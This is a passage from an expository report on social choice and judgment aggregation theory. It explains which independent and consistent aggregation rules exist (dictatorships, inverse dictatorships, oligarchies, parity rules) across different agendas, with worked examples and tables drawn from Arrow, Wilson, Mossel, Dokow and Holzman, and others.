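Sovereignty on two of the three issues is enough. If two of the functions are non-constant, the rule cannot have both a fixed yes and a fixed no, so it is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. Sovereignty on only one issue leaves 514 rules for three voters. Mossel uses a condition that looks even weaker, that no candidate always finishes first and none always finishes last. This is enough for three candidates, because every certificate rule always ranks the same candidate first or the same candidate last.

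Conditions that only require rankings to be attainable cannot exclude inverse dictatorships, which can produce every ranking. Excluding them requires a condition on the direction in which votes affect the outcome. If voter sovereignty holds, it is enough that a unanimous yes gives a collective yes on at least one issue. The full Pareto condition requires this on every issue, and also requires that a unanimous no gives a collective no.

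An inverse dictatorship is consistent only if negating every answer in a permitted combination always gives another permitted combination, which is not the case on the judges' agenda. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* contains a general result of this type for agendas on which only the number of yes answers matters. Apart from a few listed families of agendas, the independent and consistent rules are the certificate rules and the dictatorships, together with the inverse dictatorships exactly when the negation condition above holds. Suppose each voter must name exactly one of three applicants for a job. An inverse dictatorship would select two applicants, which is not permitted, so the only independent and consistent rules are the dictatorships and the three rules that each always appoint one particular applicant.

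### Mossel's proof by pivotal voters

Mossel derives the list differently. A voter is *pivotal* for an issue if, for some combination of the others' votes, changing that voter's vote changes the group's answer. The main step is a lemma that Mossel credits to the economist Salvador Barberà: if voter 1 is pivotal for "a over b" and voter 2 is pivotal for "b over c", the rule produces a cycle at some profile.

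Suppose the others' votes on "a over b" are fixed so that voter 1 decides the group's answer, and the others' votes on "b over c" are fixed so that voter 2 decides it. On "c over a", let voter 1 give the opposite of their own answer on "b over c", and let everyone else give the opposite of their answer on "a over b". Every voter has now given two different answers, so their ranking is proper whatever they answer on the remaining question. Voter 1 can still choose either answer on "a over b", and voter 2 either answer on "b over c". Together they can make the group's answers on these two questions match its answer on "c over a", which puts the group's preferences in a cycle.

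Under majority voting with three voters, voter 1 decides "a over b" when voter 2 says yes and voter 3 says no, and voter 2 decides "b over c" when voter 1 says yes and voter 3 says no. In the construction, voters 1 and 2 say no to "c over a" and voter 3 says yes, so the majority says no. Voters 1 and 2 then say no on the issues they decide. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the votes on "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" are 010 for voter 1 (the ranking b, a, c), 100 for voter 2 (a, c, b) and 001 for voter 3 (c, b, a). The majority rejects all three statements, so it puts a over c, c over b and b over a, which is a cycle.

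So if at least two of the functions are non-constant, the same voter is the only pivotal voter for each non-constant function, and the group's ranking depends on that voter's ranking alone. With a single voter there are 20 consistent rules. Six ignore the voter. Twelve fix one candidate at the top or bottom and order the other two either as the voter does or the opposite way. Of the last two, one copies the voter's whole ranking and the other reverses it. Only these last two have more than one non-constant function. The coalition proof is more direct, but Mossel wanted an argument that involves only two voters and three candidates at a time, because it can be extended to rules that are only nearly consistent.

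### Arrow, Murakami and Wilson

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) starts with majority cycles, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three alternatives. Arrow contrasts voting and markets with two other ways for a society to choose, dictatorship and convention, such as a religious code. Dictatorship and convention can be as consistent as a single person, and Arrow asks whether methods that combine many people's wishes can be too. He concludes that the methods that meet his conditions are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed ranking of two alternatives stays the same however people's values change. Arrow associates it with the Platonic idea of a social good independent of anyone's desires.

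Arrow's 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values* turned this into conditions. He required independence, "citizens' sovereignty", and "positive association of social and individual values" (Holliday and Kelley, 2020, *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*). The last two correspond to voter sovereignty and, for independent rules, monotonicity in this report. In 1957 the economist Julian Blau pointed out that the theorem also needs voters to be free to submit any ranking. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the correction but found that Blau's repaired theorem needed far stronger assumptions than Arrow's, and argued that the criticism was less serious than it looked.

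In the 1963 edition, Arrow replaced sovereignty and positive association with the Pareto condition, and textbooks have used that version since. This makes the theorem stronger because, for an independent rule, the Pareto condition is weaker than the other two together. If the rule must also be consistent, both versions allow only the same dictatorships, as the table shows.

Yasusuke Murakami's *Logic and Social Choice* (1968) was the first work to drop the Pareto condition altogether. Murakami showed that an independent rule with citizens' sovereignty either respects every unanimous preference or reverses every one, and then that it must be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. Murakami called the requirement that there be no inverse dictator "non-persecution". Holliday and Kelley derive the second result from the first by the trick used above. If a rule reverses every unanimous preference,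 its reverse respects every one, so Arrow's theorem applies to the reverse.

Robert Wilson's 1972 theorem is the better known. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021), for instance, credits Wilson with the step from dictators alone to dictators and their inverses. Wilson, like Arrow and Murakami, allowed ties in both the voters' rankings and the group's. With ties allowed, sovereignty has two versions. Murakami's requires that, for any two candidates, the group ranks the first strictly above the second at some profile. Wilson's requires only that the group ranks the first at least as high at some profile. The *null* rule, which declares all candidates equal whatever the voters think, meets Wilson's version but not Murakami's, so Wilson's theorem lists it beside the dictatorships and inverse dictatorships. When the group may not declare ties, the null rule is impossible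 and the two versions are equivalent.

Holliday and Kelley show that, for independent rules that always return a proper ranking, Wilson's condition is the same as Murakami's once the null rule is excluded. Several later writers had mistakenly concluded that Wilson's theorem was stronger because it starts from a weaker condition. Suppose such a rule meets Wilson's condition and is not null. Then at some profile it puts some candidate p strictly above some q, and at another it puts q at least as high as a third candidate r. Independence lets us combine the votes on p and q from the first profile with the votes on q and r from the second, and the group must then put p strictly above r. Repeating the step shows that the rule can put any candidate strictly above any other, which is Murakami's condition. Wilson's version of the theorem therefore adds only the null rule. Wilson went further and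 described the rules that remain when sovereignty is dropped as well.

### Ties

A second complication is that a dictator may be indifferent. Arrow and Wilson call a voter a dictator if the group follows that voter's strict preferences, which leaves open what happens when the dictator ranks two candidates equally. So every surviving rule must meet the conditions in their theorems, but some rules that meet those conditions are not independent.

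*Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) gives an example with two voters and three candidates, in which voter 1 is the dictator. When voter 1 ties all three candidates, the group also ties them if voter 2 does, and otherwise separates the third candidate from the first two. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition but violates independence, because the group's comparison of the second and third candidates can change when voter 2's opinion of the first one changes.

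They call the complete structure a "chain of command". In a company that must rank four projects, the chief executive's strict preferences are final. If the chief executive ties two of the projects, the choice between them may pass to another executive and then, if that person is also indifferent, to a fixed order. A tie between the other two may go to a majority vote of the staff. But if three projects are tied, the chief executive cannot give each of the three comparisons to a different person, because the results could form a cycle. The exact condition is recursive. A rule that sorts the candidates into fixed levels must settle the dictator's ties. Within a level, it may use another dictator, whose ties pass on in the same way, or declare all the candidates equal. A level of two candidates can use any rule.

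Ties also make it harder to say who deserves credit for the theorem on strict rankings. Mossel argued in 2009 that Wilson's theorem does not imply it, because an impossibility proved for a large set of permitted votes need not hold on a smaller set. That is true in general, and Campbell and Kelly's *On the Arrow and Wilson impossibility theorems* (2003) gives examples of restricted sets of rankings on which only one of Arrow's and Wilson's conclusions is true. But in later lecture notes, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Mossel writes that the classification follows easily from Wilson's theorem.

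The later view is correct. Any rule for strict rankings can be extended to voters who may submit ties by breaking each voter's ties alphabetically and then applying the rule. The extended rule is independent and consistent, so Wilson's theorem applies to it, and the original rule is its restriction to profiles without ties. Mossel supplied the exact list of rules, which Wilson had not.

### Four or more candidates

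For any number of candidates, Mossel's theorem shows that every independent and consistent rule for strict rankings divides the candidates into ordered blocks of one or more. The group always ranks every member of an earlier block above every member of a later one. Within a block of three or more, the group copies or reverses the ranking of one fixed voter. Within a block of two, the group's ranking can be any non-constant function of the votes on that pair.

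Mossel proves this by adding candidates one at a time, but it also follows quickly from the list for three candidates. Two candidates are *contested* if the group's ranking of them depends on the votes. Suppose a and b are contested, and so are b and c. Then at least two of the functions on these three candidates are non-constant, so the rule there is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, and a and c are contested too. The candidates therefore divide into blocks, and two candidates are contested exactly when they are in the same block.

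Next, take a contested pair, a and b, and a candidate c from another block. If the group always put a above c and c above b, it would always put a above b, and the pair would not be contested. So a and b lie on the same side of c, and the blocks come in a fixed order. Within a block of three or more, every set of three has a dictator or an inverse dictator. Two sets of three that share a pair must have the same voter in the same role, because that voter decides the shared pair. We can get from any set of three to any other by exchanging one candidate at a time, so one voter is the dictator or inverse dictator of the whole block.

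Suppose a foundation ranks five grant applications and always puts the two renewals, a and b, above the three new applications, c, d and e. Its three trustees rank a against b by majority vote. Trustee 2 is an expert in the field of the new applications, and the group adopts that trustee's order for them.

| | Ranking, best first | Is a better than b? | Order of c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | c, a, d, b, e | yes | c, d, e |
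| Trustee 2 | e, d, b, a, c | no | e, d, c |
| Trustee 3 | d, a, b, e, c | yes | d, e, c |
| Group | a, b, e, d, c | yes | e, d, c |

Five candidates give ten pairwise comparisons. The policy fixes six of them, trustee 2 decides three and the majority decides one. The result is a proper ranking whatever the trustees submit, but it violates the Pareto condition because the group ranks b above d even though all three trustees prefer d to b.

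No part of the policy can be relaxed by itself. If the trustees voted on b against c, then a, b and c would be in one block, and that block would also include d and e because c is contested with both. A single trustee would then have to decide every comparison. The trustees also can't use majority voting on c, d and e, because it can produce a cycle among three candidates.

Rules like the foundation's are neither dictatorships nor certificate rules in the sense used so far. The fixed answers on six comparisons, together with trustee 2's order, which changes with the votes, guarantee a proper ranking. The fixed answers alone would still allow c, d and e to form a cycle. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* calls this mixture the "dictatorial-certificate type" and notes that it first appears with four candidates, for instance when a dictator orders three candidates above a fixed last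 one.

The theorem's formula gives 5,898,426 consistent rules among the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ independent rules for five candidates and three voters. About 98 percent of the consistent rules have two contested pairs and one candidate alone in a block, so they contain no dictator over three or more candidates. Voter sovereignty on every pair puts all the candidates in one block, which leaves six rules, and the Pareto condition leaves three.

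With four or more candidates, requiring that nobody always finishes first or last no longer leaves only dictatorships. In an example from *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009), a and b always rank above c and d, and any method, such as majority voting, decides the order within each pair. Either a or b can come first, and either c or d can come last. Mossel concludes that none of the independent and consistent rules is desirable, because each either has a dictator over some of the candidates or always ranks some candidates above others. That judgment is hard to dispute for a group that chooses its rule without knowing who the candidates are, but it is too harsh for the foundation, whose fixed order expresses a policy that the trustees may have good reasons to keep.

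### Infinitely many voters

We can prove that the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter, or a filter on the judges' agenda, without assuming that the electorate is finite. Only the last step, where we intersect all the winning coalitions one after another, requires that assumption. Economists sometimes model very large populations, or a society that includes all future generations, as infinite, and then this step can fail.

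The oligarchy result has its simplest counterexample with infinitely many judges. Suppose there is one judge for every natural number, and the group accepts a proposition when all but finitely many judges accept it. If only finitely many judges reject A and only finitely many reject B, then only finitely many reject at least one of them, so the group accepts "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B. The rule is independent and consistent and satisfies the Pareto condition. It also treats all judges alike, since swapping their votes doesn't change whether finitely many reject a proposition. But no single judge's dissent affects the outcome, so no judge belongs to every winning coalition and the rule is not an oligarchy.

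This rule does not work for rankings. If the even-numbered voters put a over b and the odd-numbered voters put b over a, infinitely many voters oppose each answer, so neither coalition wins. An ultrafilter must contain one of the two. It can contain all the coalitions that omit only finitely many voters, but for any other coalition it must contain either that coalition or its complement, and the intersection of any two winning coalitions must also win. The axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them, implies that such ultrafilters exist. The other usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove this.

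Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970 that, with infinitely many voters, some rule satisfies independence, consistency and the Pareto condition and has no dictator. According to a footnote in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, Blau apparently knew this in 1960 but never published a proof. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann then showed, in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), that the winning coalitions of any rule satisfying these three conditions form an ultrafilter, and that the rule has a dictator exactly when some voter belongs to every winning coalition.

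An infinite electorate allows rules without a dictator, but this is a poor escape from Arrow's theorem because small groups can still decide the outcome. Suppose the voters are divided into a thousand groups. Two groups cannot both win, because they have no member in common. Nor can all of them lose, because their complements would then all win, and so would the overlap of those complements, which is empty. So exactly one group wins, and when its members agree on a comparison, they get their way against the other 999. The same is true of a million groups. If the electorate is a continuum that can be cut into equal shares, some winning coalitions contain as small a share of the voters as we like. The rule also cannot treat voters alike. Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters form a winning coalition, so exchanging each even-numbered voter's ranking with an odd-numbered neighbor's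 can reverse the result.

The early proofs show that such rules exist but don't construct one. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* constructs an example for a society with one voter for each natural number, and shows how to work out the group's preference between two candidates from a description of the votes. The procedure needs an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can.

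## Which agendas force an oligarchy, a dictatorship or neither

Independence, consistency and the Pareto condition allow every oligarchy on the judges' agenda but only dictatorships on rankings. The conditions are the same, so the difference comes from the agenda. On another agenda, a group can decide by whether the number of yes votes is odd, and on yet another it can use majority voting or a huge number of other rules.

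### Premises and conclusions

Nehring and Puppe answer this question for *truth-functional* agendas, which consist of premises and of conclusions whose answers follow from those on the premises. The premises are logically independent, so a voter can combine answers on them freely. Nehring and Puppe also require the agenda to be *irreducible*, meaning that it does not split into two sets of questions with no logical connection between them. If it did, the group could copy one voter on one set and another voter on the other.

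The theorem covers independent and monotonic rules that can produce every permitted combination of answers. For independent and monotonic rules, this last condition is equivalent to the Pareto condition. On an irreducible truth-functional agenda, a rule covered by the theorem can differ from a dictatorship exactly when the agenda is *conjunctive*, meaning that each conclusion or its negation is a conjunction of premises or negated premises, and that no premise occurs plain in one conjunction and negated in another. On a conjunctive agenda, the rules are the oligarchies, all with the same default.

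"A or B" meets the condition because its negation is "not A and not B". Its agenda is the judges' agenda with yes and no swapped, so the default is yes on every issue, and the group says yes unless every member of the coalition says no. "A implies B", read as "not A, or B", also meets the condition because its negation is "A and not B". Its default is no on A and yes on both B and "A implies B".

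| Conclusion | Permitted answers (A, B, conclusion) | Default | Two members answer | Group answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 000, 010, 100, 111 | 000 | 100 and 010 | 000 |
| A or B | 000, 011, 101, 111 | 111 | 101 and 011 | 111 |
| A implies B | 001, 011, 100, 111 | 011 | 111 and 001 | 011 |

The group cannot choose its default, which has odd consequences in court. Under an oligarchy of all nine judges, any one judge can clear the defendant if liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. If either breach or negligence is enough for liability, a single judge who finds negligence can impose liability even if the other eight disagree.

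An agenda with a single conclusion is conjunctive if exactly one combination of answers on the premises makes the conclusion true, or exactly one makes it false. Suppose a candidate gets tenure if their research is good and either their teaching or their service is good. Three of the eight combinations lead to tenure, so the agenda is not conjunctive. An oligarchy whose default answer is no can then be inconsistent. If one member accepts research and teaching but not service, and another accepts research and service but not teaching, the group grants tenure to a candidate it considers good at neither teaching nor service. By the theorem, no other default guarantees consistency either.

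Conclusions that don't force a dictatorship individually can do so together if they require different defaults on the same proposition. An agenda with both "A and B" and "A or B" allows only dictatorships, because "A and B" requires the default on A to be no, while "A or B" requires it to be yes. "A implies B" and "B implies C" conflict over B in the same way. But "A implies C" and "B implies C" are compatible, with defaults of no on A and B and yes on C.

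If voters may submit cyclic preferences, they can answer "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" in any combination, so majority voting is consistent. The agenda changes if voters must also judge, for each candidate, whether that candidate beats both others. Judging that a does so implies "a over b", and judging that b does so implies its negation. Nehring and Puppe conclude that only dictatorships remain on this larger agenda, even though preferences need not be transitive.

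They also find that letting premises constrain one another never makes non-dictatorial rules easier to obtain on truth-functional agendas. Suppose a department grades candidates on research and teaching and hires anyone with at least ten points in total. The issues are "at least one point for research", "at least two points for research", and so on, the same for teaching, and the hiring decision. Some members give a candidate four points for research and six for teaching, and the others give six and four. Under the unanimity rule, the candidate gets four points for each, eight in total, yet everyone has voted to hire.

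### Exclusive or

Suppose a panel must decide whether one witness lied (A), whether another lied (B), and whether exactly one of them did. The third proposition is true in two of the four possible cases for A and B, so the agenda, {000, 011, 101, 110}, is not conjunctive.

| | Witness 1 lied | Witness 2 lied | Exactly one lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
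| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Majority voting gives a contradiction. The parity rule gives a consistent but strange answer, since the group finds that both witnesses lied, although no voter believes this.

To see why parity always works here, write x⊕y for the list that has a 1 wherever exactly one of x and y has a 1. If x and y are the votes on A and B, the votes on the conclusion are x⊕y. A rule (f, g, h) is therefore consistent if and only if

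h(x⊕y) = f(x)⊕g(y) for all lists x and y.

Let each function return 1 when an odd number of voters in a fixed coalition R say yes. The number of yes votes in R on x⊕y is the sum of those on x and y, minus twice the number of voters in R who say yes to both. Subtracting an even number does not change parity, so the equation holds. If R has an odd number of members, the rule satisfies the Pareto condition, because a unanimous yes produces a yes and a unanimous no produces a no. If R had an even number of members, a unanimous yes would produce a no.

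When the agenda is p, q and "exactly one of p and q", the only independent and consistent rules that satisfy the Pareto condition accept a proposition exactly when an odd number of voters in a fixed odd-sized group R accept it. Let f, g and h be the rules for the three propositions, and let x and y list the votes on p and q, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Consistency requires h(x⊕y) = f(x)⊕g(y), where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. The Pareto condition requires f and g to return 0 when everyone votes no, so setting y and then x to all 0s gives h = f = g, and therefore f(x⊕y) = f(x)⊕f(y). Any x is the sum of lists in which only one voter says yes, so f(x) is 1 exactly when x contains an odd number of yes votes from R, the set of voters whose lone yes yields yes. R has an odd number of members because a unanimous yes must yield yes.

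Three voters form four odd coalitions, which give three dictatorships and the parity rule for all three voters. Five voters form sixteen, five of which give dictatorships. Monotonicity excludes every parity rule that isn't a dictatorship, because under such a rule a second yes from a member of R can turn the group's yes into a no.

Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive". That seems fair, since with three voters the parity rule sides with the minority whenever the vote is split. The rule is also not monotonic, which leaves it open to manipulation and so removes the best argument for independence. Nehring and Puppe remark that they know of no interesting method that is independent but not monotonic.

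Monotonicity is an extra assumption that Arrow's theorem in its Pareto form does not need. Dokow and Holzman's companion paper of 2009, on truth-functional agendas, drops it. Oligarchies are still the only rules on conjunctive agendas. Parity rules appear only if every conclusion can be expressed with "not" and "if and only if", and dictatorships are the only rules in the remaining cases.

| Premises | Possible conclusions | Oligarchies | Odd parity rules | Dictatorships only |
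|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 218 | 16 | 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 64,594 | 32 | 2 | 64,560 |

With two premises and one conclusion, as in the doctrinal paradox, the Pareto condition never forces a dictatorship. Dokow and Holzman suggest that this may explain why List and Pettit made stronger assumptions in the first impossibility theorem. With more premises, nearly every conclusion forces a dictatorship.

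### Not both A and B

Szegedy and Xu (2018), in *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit*, imagine a murder trial in which the jury agrees that the murderer must have had a knife. Let A be "the suspect had no knife" and B "the suspect was the murderer". A juror can accept at most one of these, so the agenda is {00, 01, 10}.

Majority voting is consistent here for any odd number of jurors. If majorities accepted both A and B, the two majorities would share a juror who had accepted both, which is inconsistent. More generally, an independent rule is consistent exactly when every coalition that wins on A overlaps every coalition that wins on B. With three jurors, 416 of the 4,096 independent rules that satisfy the Pareto condition are consistent. With five jurors, the whole jury must win on each issue, and we can choose separately for each issue which three- and four-member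 coalitions also win. These choices alone give 2³⁰ consistent rules, more than a billion, which is too many to list.

A *minimal forbidden combination* is a set of answers that no voter may give together, although any proper part of it is permitted. Majority voting is consistent exactly when every minimal forbidden combination involves only two issues. If one involves three or more, three voters can each depart from it on a different issue. Each voter's answers can then be part of a permitted combination, but the majority returns the forbidden one. Agendas with no minimal forbidden combination of three or more issues are called *median spaces*. Dokow and Holzman prove that only median spaces and the parity agendas allow a non-dictatorial rule that treats every issue and its negation alike and satisfies the Pareto condition.

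### A test for any agenda

Dokow and Holzman's main theorem covers all agendas, truth-functional or not, and uses a notion of conditional entailment from Nehring and Puppe. An answer p *leads to* an answer q on a different issue if some minimal forbidden combination contains p and the opposite of q. Given the rest of that combination, p then entails q. An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of such steps leads from every answer to every other answer, including its own opposite.

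The agenda for ranking three candidates is totally blocked. Its minimal forbidden combinations are yes to all three comparisons (111) and no to all three (000), so a yes on any comparison leads to a no on each of the others, and a no leads to a yes. The path from "a over b" to "not b over c", "c over a", "not a over b", "b over c", "not c over a" and back to "a over b" therefore passes through all six answers.

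The judges' agenda is not totally blocked, because a no on one proposition never leads to a yes on another. That would require a minimal forbidden combination with two noes, and each of the agenda's minimal forbidden combinations has only one. They are a no on A with a yes on the conclusion, a no on B with a yes on the conclusion, and a yes on both premises with a no on the conclusion.

An agenda is *affine* if adding any three permitted combinations issue by issue, and keeping only whether each sum is odd or even, always gives another permitted combination. Equivalently, parity conditions alone determine which combinations are permitted. The exclusive-or agenda is affine because its only condition is that the number of yes answers is even. The judges' agenda is not affine, because 000, 010 and 100 are permitted but their sum, 110, is not. The agenda of rankings of three candidates is not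 affine either, because it has six permitted combinations and the number in an affine agenda is always a power of two.

If both answers are possible on every issue, dictatorships are the only independent and consistent rules that satisfy the Pareto condition, for any number of voters, exactly when the agenda is totally blocked and not affine.

The proof again uses winning coalitions, where a coalition S wins for p if the group answers p when exactly the members of S do. Suppose p leads to q and S wins for p. Let the members of S answer p and q, let the others give the opposite of both, and let everyone follow the minimal forbidden combination on its other issues. Each voter departs from that combination on exactly one issue, so these answers are permitted. If S did not win for q, the group would return the forbidden combination. So S wins for q too, and on a totally blocked agenda the same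 coalitions win for every answer on every issue.

A totally blocked agenda also has a minimal forbidden combination of three or more issues. If every minimal forbidden combination had only two, each step in a chain would be a plain entailment, and a yes on an issue would entail a no on the same issue. Suppose a winning coalition divides into S and T, and neither part wins. Take three issues from the longer combination, and let S depart from it only on the first, T only on the second and everyone else only on the third. The dissenters lose on each issue, so the collective judgment is the forbidden combination. S or T must therefore win, and by starting with the whole electorate and repeatedly dividing the winning part, we reach a voter who wins alone.

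All this also holds for parity rules. In the parity rule with three voters, each voter alone is a winning coalition, but no pair is. If the agenda is not affine, some permitted answers differ from a minimal forbidden combination in exactly two places. A similar construction with those answers shows that any coalition that contains a winning one also wins, so the voter who wins alone is a dictator.

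For the converse, parity rules work on affine agendas. If the agenda is not totally blocked, we can divide the answers into two sets, V and W, so that no answer in V leads to one in W. With two voters, the group copies voter 1 on issues whose answers both lie in V and voter 2 on issues whose answers both lie in W. If an issue has one answer in each set, the answer in V is the default, and the group adopts it when either voter gives it. On the judges' agenda, V contains the noes and W the yeses, so the rule is the oligarchy of the two voters. An oligarchy's default therefore consists of the answers from which no chain of entailments leads to an answer outside the default.

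In 1975 Wilson found a sufficient condition for an agenda to force a dictatorship, using opposite pairs of forbidden combinations such as 111 and 000. The condition is enough to prove Arrow's theorem, but some agendas that force a dictatorship do not meet it.

The affine exception can arise among preferences too. Kalai expected Arrow's theorem to hold for four or more candidates whenever voters must choose from a restricted class of pairwise comparisons that treats all candidates alike. Beigman found exceptions, and Dokow and Holzman trace them to affine agendas. In one example, each of four candidates must win an odd number of its three comparisons. One candidate then beats the other three, which form a cycle. Eight combinations of results meet this requirement, and three voters can aggregate them by parity.

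### A finite check

The theorem applies to any number of voters, but two or three are enough to test an agenda. Any rule for a large electorate gives rules for a small one if we let blocks of voters submit identical answers. We can also feed the results of some rules into another. On each issue, the functions obtained in these ways form a family closed under composition, and Emil Post classified all such families. If every function in a family satisfies the Pareto condition and at least one doesn't simply copy a single voter, the family contains "and", "or", three-voter majority or three-voter parity.

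*Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos, 2015) gives a test for whole agendas. An agenda allows a non-dictatorial rule exactly when it allows majority on every issue, parity on every issue, or some non-dictatorial rule for two voters. On each yes/no issue, a two-voter rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must use "and", use "or", copy the first voter or copy the second. With three issues there are 4³ = 64 such rules, two of which are dictatorships. With the six comparisons among four candidates there are 4⁶ = 4,096.

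| Agenda | Three-voter majority | Three-voter parity | Non-dictatorial two-voter rules that work | All rules that satisfy the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Fails | Fails | 1 of 62 | Oligarchies |
| Rankings of three candidates | Fails | Fails | 0 of 62 | Dictatorships |
| Exclusive or | Fails | Works | 0 of 62 | Odd parity rules |
| Not both | Works | Fails | 7 of 14 | No short list |

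Apart from dictatorships, only one two-voter rule is independent, consistent and Pareto on the judges' agenda, and it uses "and" on every issue. On the "not both" agenda there are seven, including the rule that accepts A if both voters do and B if either does. For rankings, the profile 110, 011, 101 rules out both three-voter candidates, because majority gives 111 and parity gives 000, neither of which is a consistent ranking.

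Majority is redundant when all issues are yes/no questions. If majority works on an agenda with at least three permitted combinations, fixing the third voter's answers suitably gives a non-dictatorial rule for the other two. On the "not both" agenda, for example, fixing them at 00 turns majority into "and". If only two combinations are permitted, parity works. Kirousis and colleagues also show that an agenda is totally blocked exactly when no non-dictatorial two-voter rule works, so the check agrees with Dokow and Holzman's theorem.

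Szegedy and Xu reached the theorem by a similar route and explain why only parity can work on a totally blocked agenda. Every issue on such an agenda must use the same function. If that function is "or", no minimal forbidden combination can contain two yeses, because two voters who each changed a different one of them to a no would together produce the combination. Then a yes on one issue can never lead to a no on another, so the agenda is not totally blocked. The same argument excludes "and". Majority requires every minimal forbidden combination to have two issues, and we have already seen that this is impossible on a totally blocked agenda.

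An agenda that doesn't force a dictatorship may still allow only rules that copy individual voters. Suppose a club ranks three candidates for president and three for treasurer. It can avoid a dictatorship by copying voter 1's ranking for president and voter 2's for treasurer, but no other type of rule is available. *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019) distinguishes rules that only copy different voters from rules that do more.

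For agendas that are not totally blocked, Szegedy and Xu refine the classification issue by issue. On each issue, either every rule copies a voter or some rule uses "and", "or", majority or parity. Kirousis and colleagues ask when a single rule can avoid copying on all issues at once. For yes/no questions, this is possible exactly when some three-voter rule uses three-way "and", three-way "or", majority or parity on each issue. The club fails this stricter test, which I think better measures whether a group has escaped dictatorship. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* extends the classification to rules that violate the Pareto condition.

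### Oligarchs, equal treatment and vetoes

A group that avoids a dictator may still have an oligarchy. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, use the same chains of entailment to find the agendas that allow rules other than oligarchies, without assuming monotonicity. Two answers are *linked* if a chain leads from each to the other. All rules are oligarchies exactly when the agenda is not affine and, for any two issues, each answer on one is linked to an answer on the other. The judges' agenda meets this linking condition because all the yeses are linked to one another and so are all the noes.

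Whether an anonymous rule exists depends on whether some answer is linked to its own opposite. If none is, as on the judges' agenda, groups of every size have an anonymous rule, and the judges can use the unanimity rule whatever their number. If some answer is linked to its opposite, no even-sized group has an anonymous rule, and the condition for odd-sized groups is more complicated. On the exclusive-or agenda, every answer is linked to its opposite, and only an odd-sized group can decide anonymously, by using the parity rule of the whole electorate.

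An anonymous rule may still give every voter a veto, as the unanimity rule does. Dietrich and List therefore also ask when the group can always follow n − 1 voters who submit identical answers, whatever the remaining voter thinks. This is possible for large enough groups exactly when no two non-equivalent answers are linked. The "not both" agenda meets this condition, but the judges' agenda, rankings and exclusive or do not.

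The group must also have more voters than there are issues in the longest minimal forbidden combination. Otherwise, each voter could reject a different answer in that combination and accept the rest. Each answer would then have at least n − 1 supporters, so the group would have to accept them all.

Whether a group escapes vetoes can depend on the meaning of "if". In the standard truth table, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, so a voter who rejects it must accept A and reject B. In ordinary speech, one can deny that a strike would close the factory without predicting a strike. If the agenda uses "if" in this ordinary sense, the only forbidden combination is to accept A, accept "if A then B" and reject B, so no answer to one question settles another by itself.

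A group of four voters can accept A when at least three of them accept it, accept the conditional by the same rule, and reject B when at least three reject it. The group then never accepts A and the conditional while rejecting B. Each of the three groups of voters behind those decisions would leave out at most one voter, so at least one voter would belong to all three and hold that forbidden combination. Under the reading of "if" used in the table, only oligarchies are possible for the same three questions.

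Dietrich and List's last condition concerns disjunctions that are not on the agenda. If every voter accepts at least one of two answers, the group must also accept at least one of them. Outside the median spaces, only dictatorships satisfy this condition together with independence and consistency. On the judges' agenda, the unanimity rule violates the condition when one judge answers 100 and the others answer 010. Every judge then accepts A or B, but the group rejects both.

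## What changes when voter sovereignty replaces the Pareto condition

Dokow and Holzman's test for agendas assumes the Pareto condition. Replacing that condition with voter sovereignty would leave the same rules on the judges' agenda, but on rankings it also allows the inverse dictatorships. We can see which rules sovereignty adds on other agendas by looking at what a rule does when all voters submit the same answers.

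### One voter in place of many

When every voter submits the same permitted combination, an independent rule acts like a rule for one voter, which this report calls the *relabelling*. On each issue, the relabelling either keeps the answer, reverses it, always returns 0 or always returns 1. If the original rule is consistent, its relabelling turns every permitted combination into a permitted one. The Pareto condition requires the relabelling to keep every answer.

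Suppose the relabelling keeps the answers on some issues and reverses them on the rest. Applying it twice restores the original answers, so applying it to the group's answers gives a consistent rule that satisfies the Pareto condition. The original rule is therefore a Pareto rule with the group's answers reversed on some issues.

On rankings of three candidates, such a relabelling must reverse all the answers or none, but other agendas allow partial reversals. Suppose a panel must find fraud exactly when money is missing and exactly one of two witnesses lied. Reversing the answers about both witnesses keeps the verdict on fraud correct, so the group can copy voter 1 on the money and the fraud and contradict voter 1 about both witnesses. Chase and Filmus (2023), in *Generalized polymorphisms*, describe all the independent and consistent rules for agendas with a single conclusion, without any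 side condition. Their list implies that, for a panel of three in this example, only the three dictatorships satisfy the Pareto condition, while six rules satisfy sovereignty: each dictatorship and its partial reversal.

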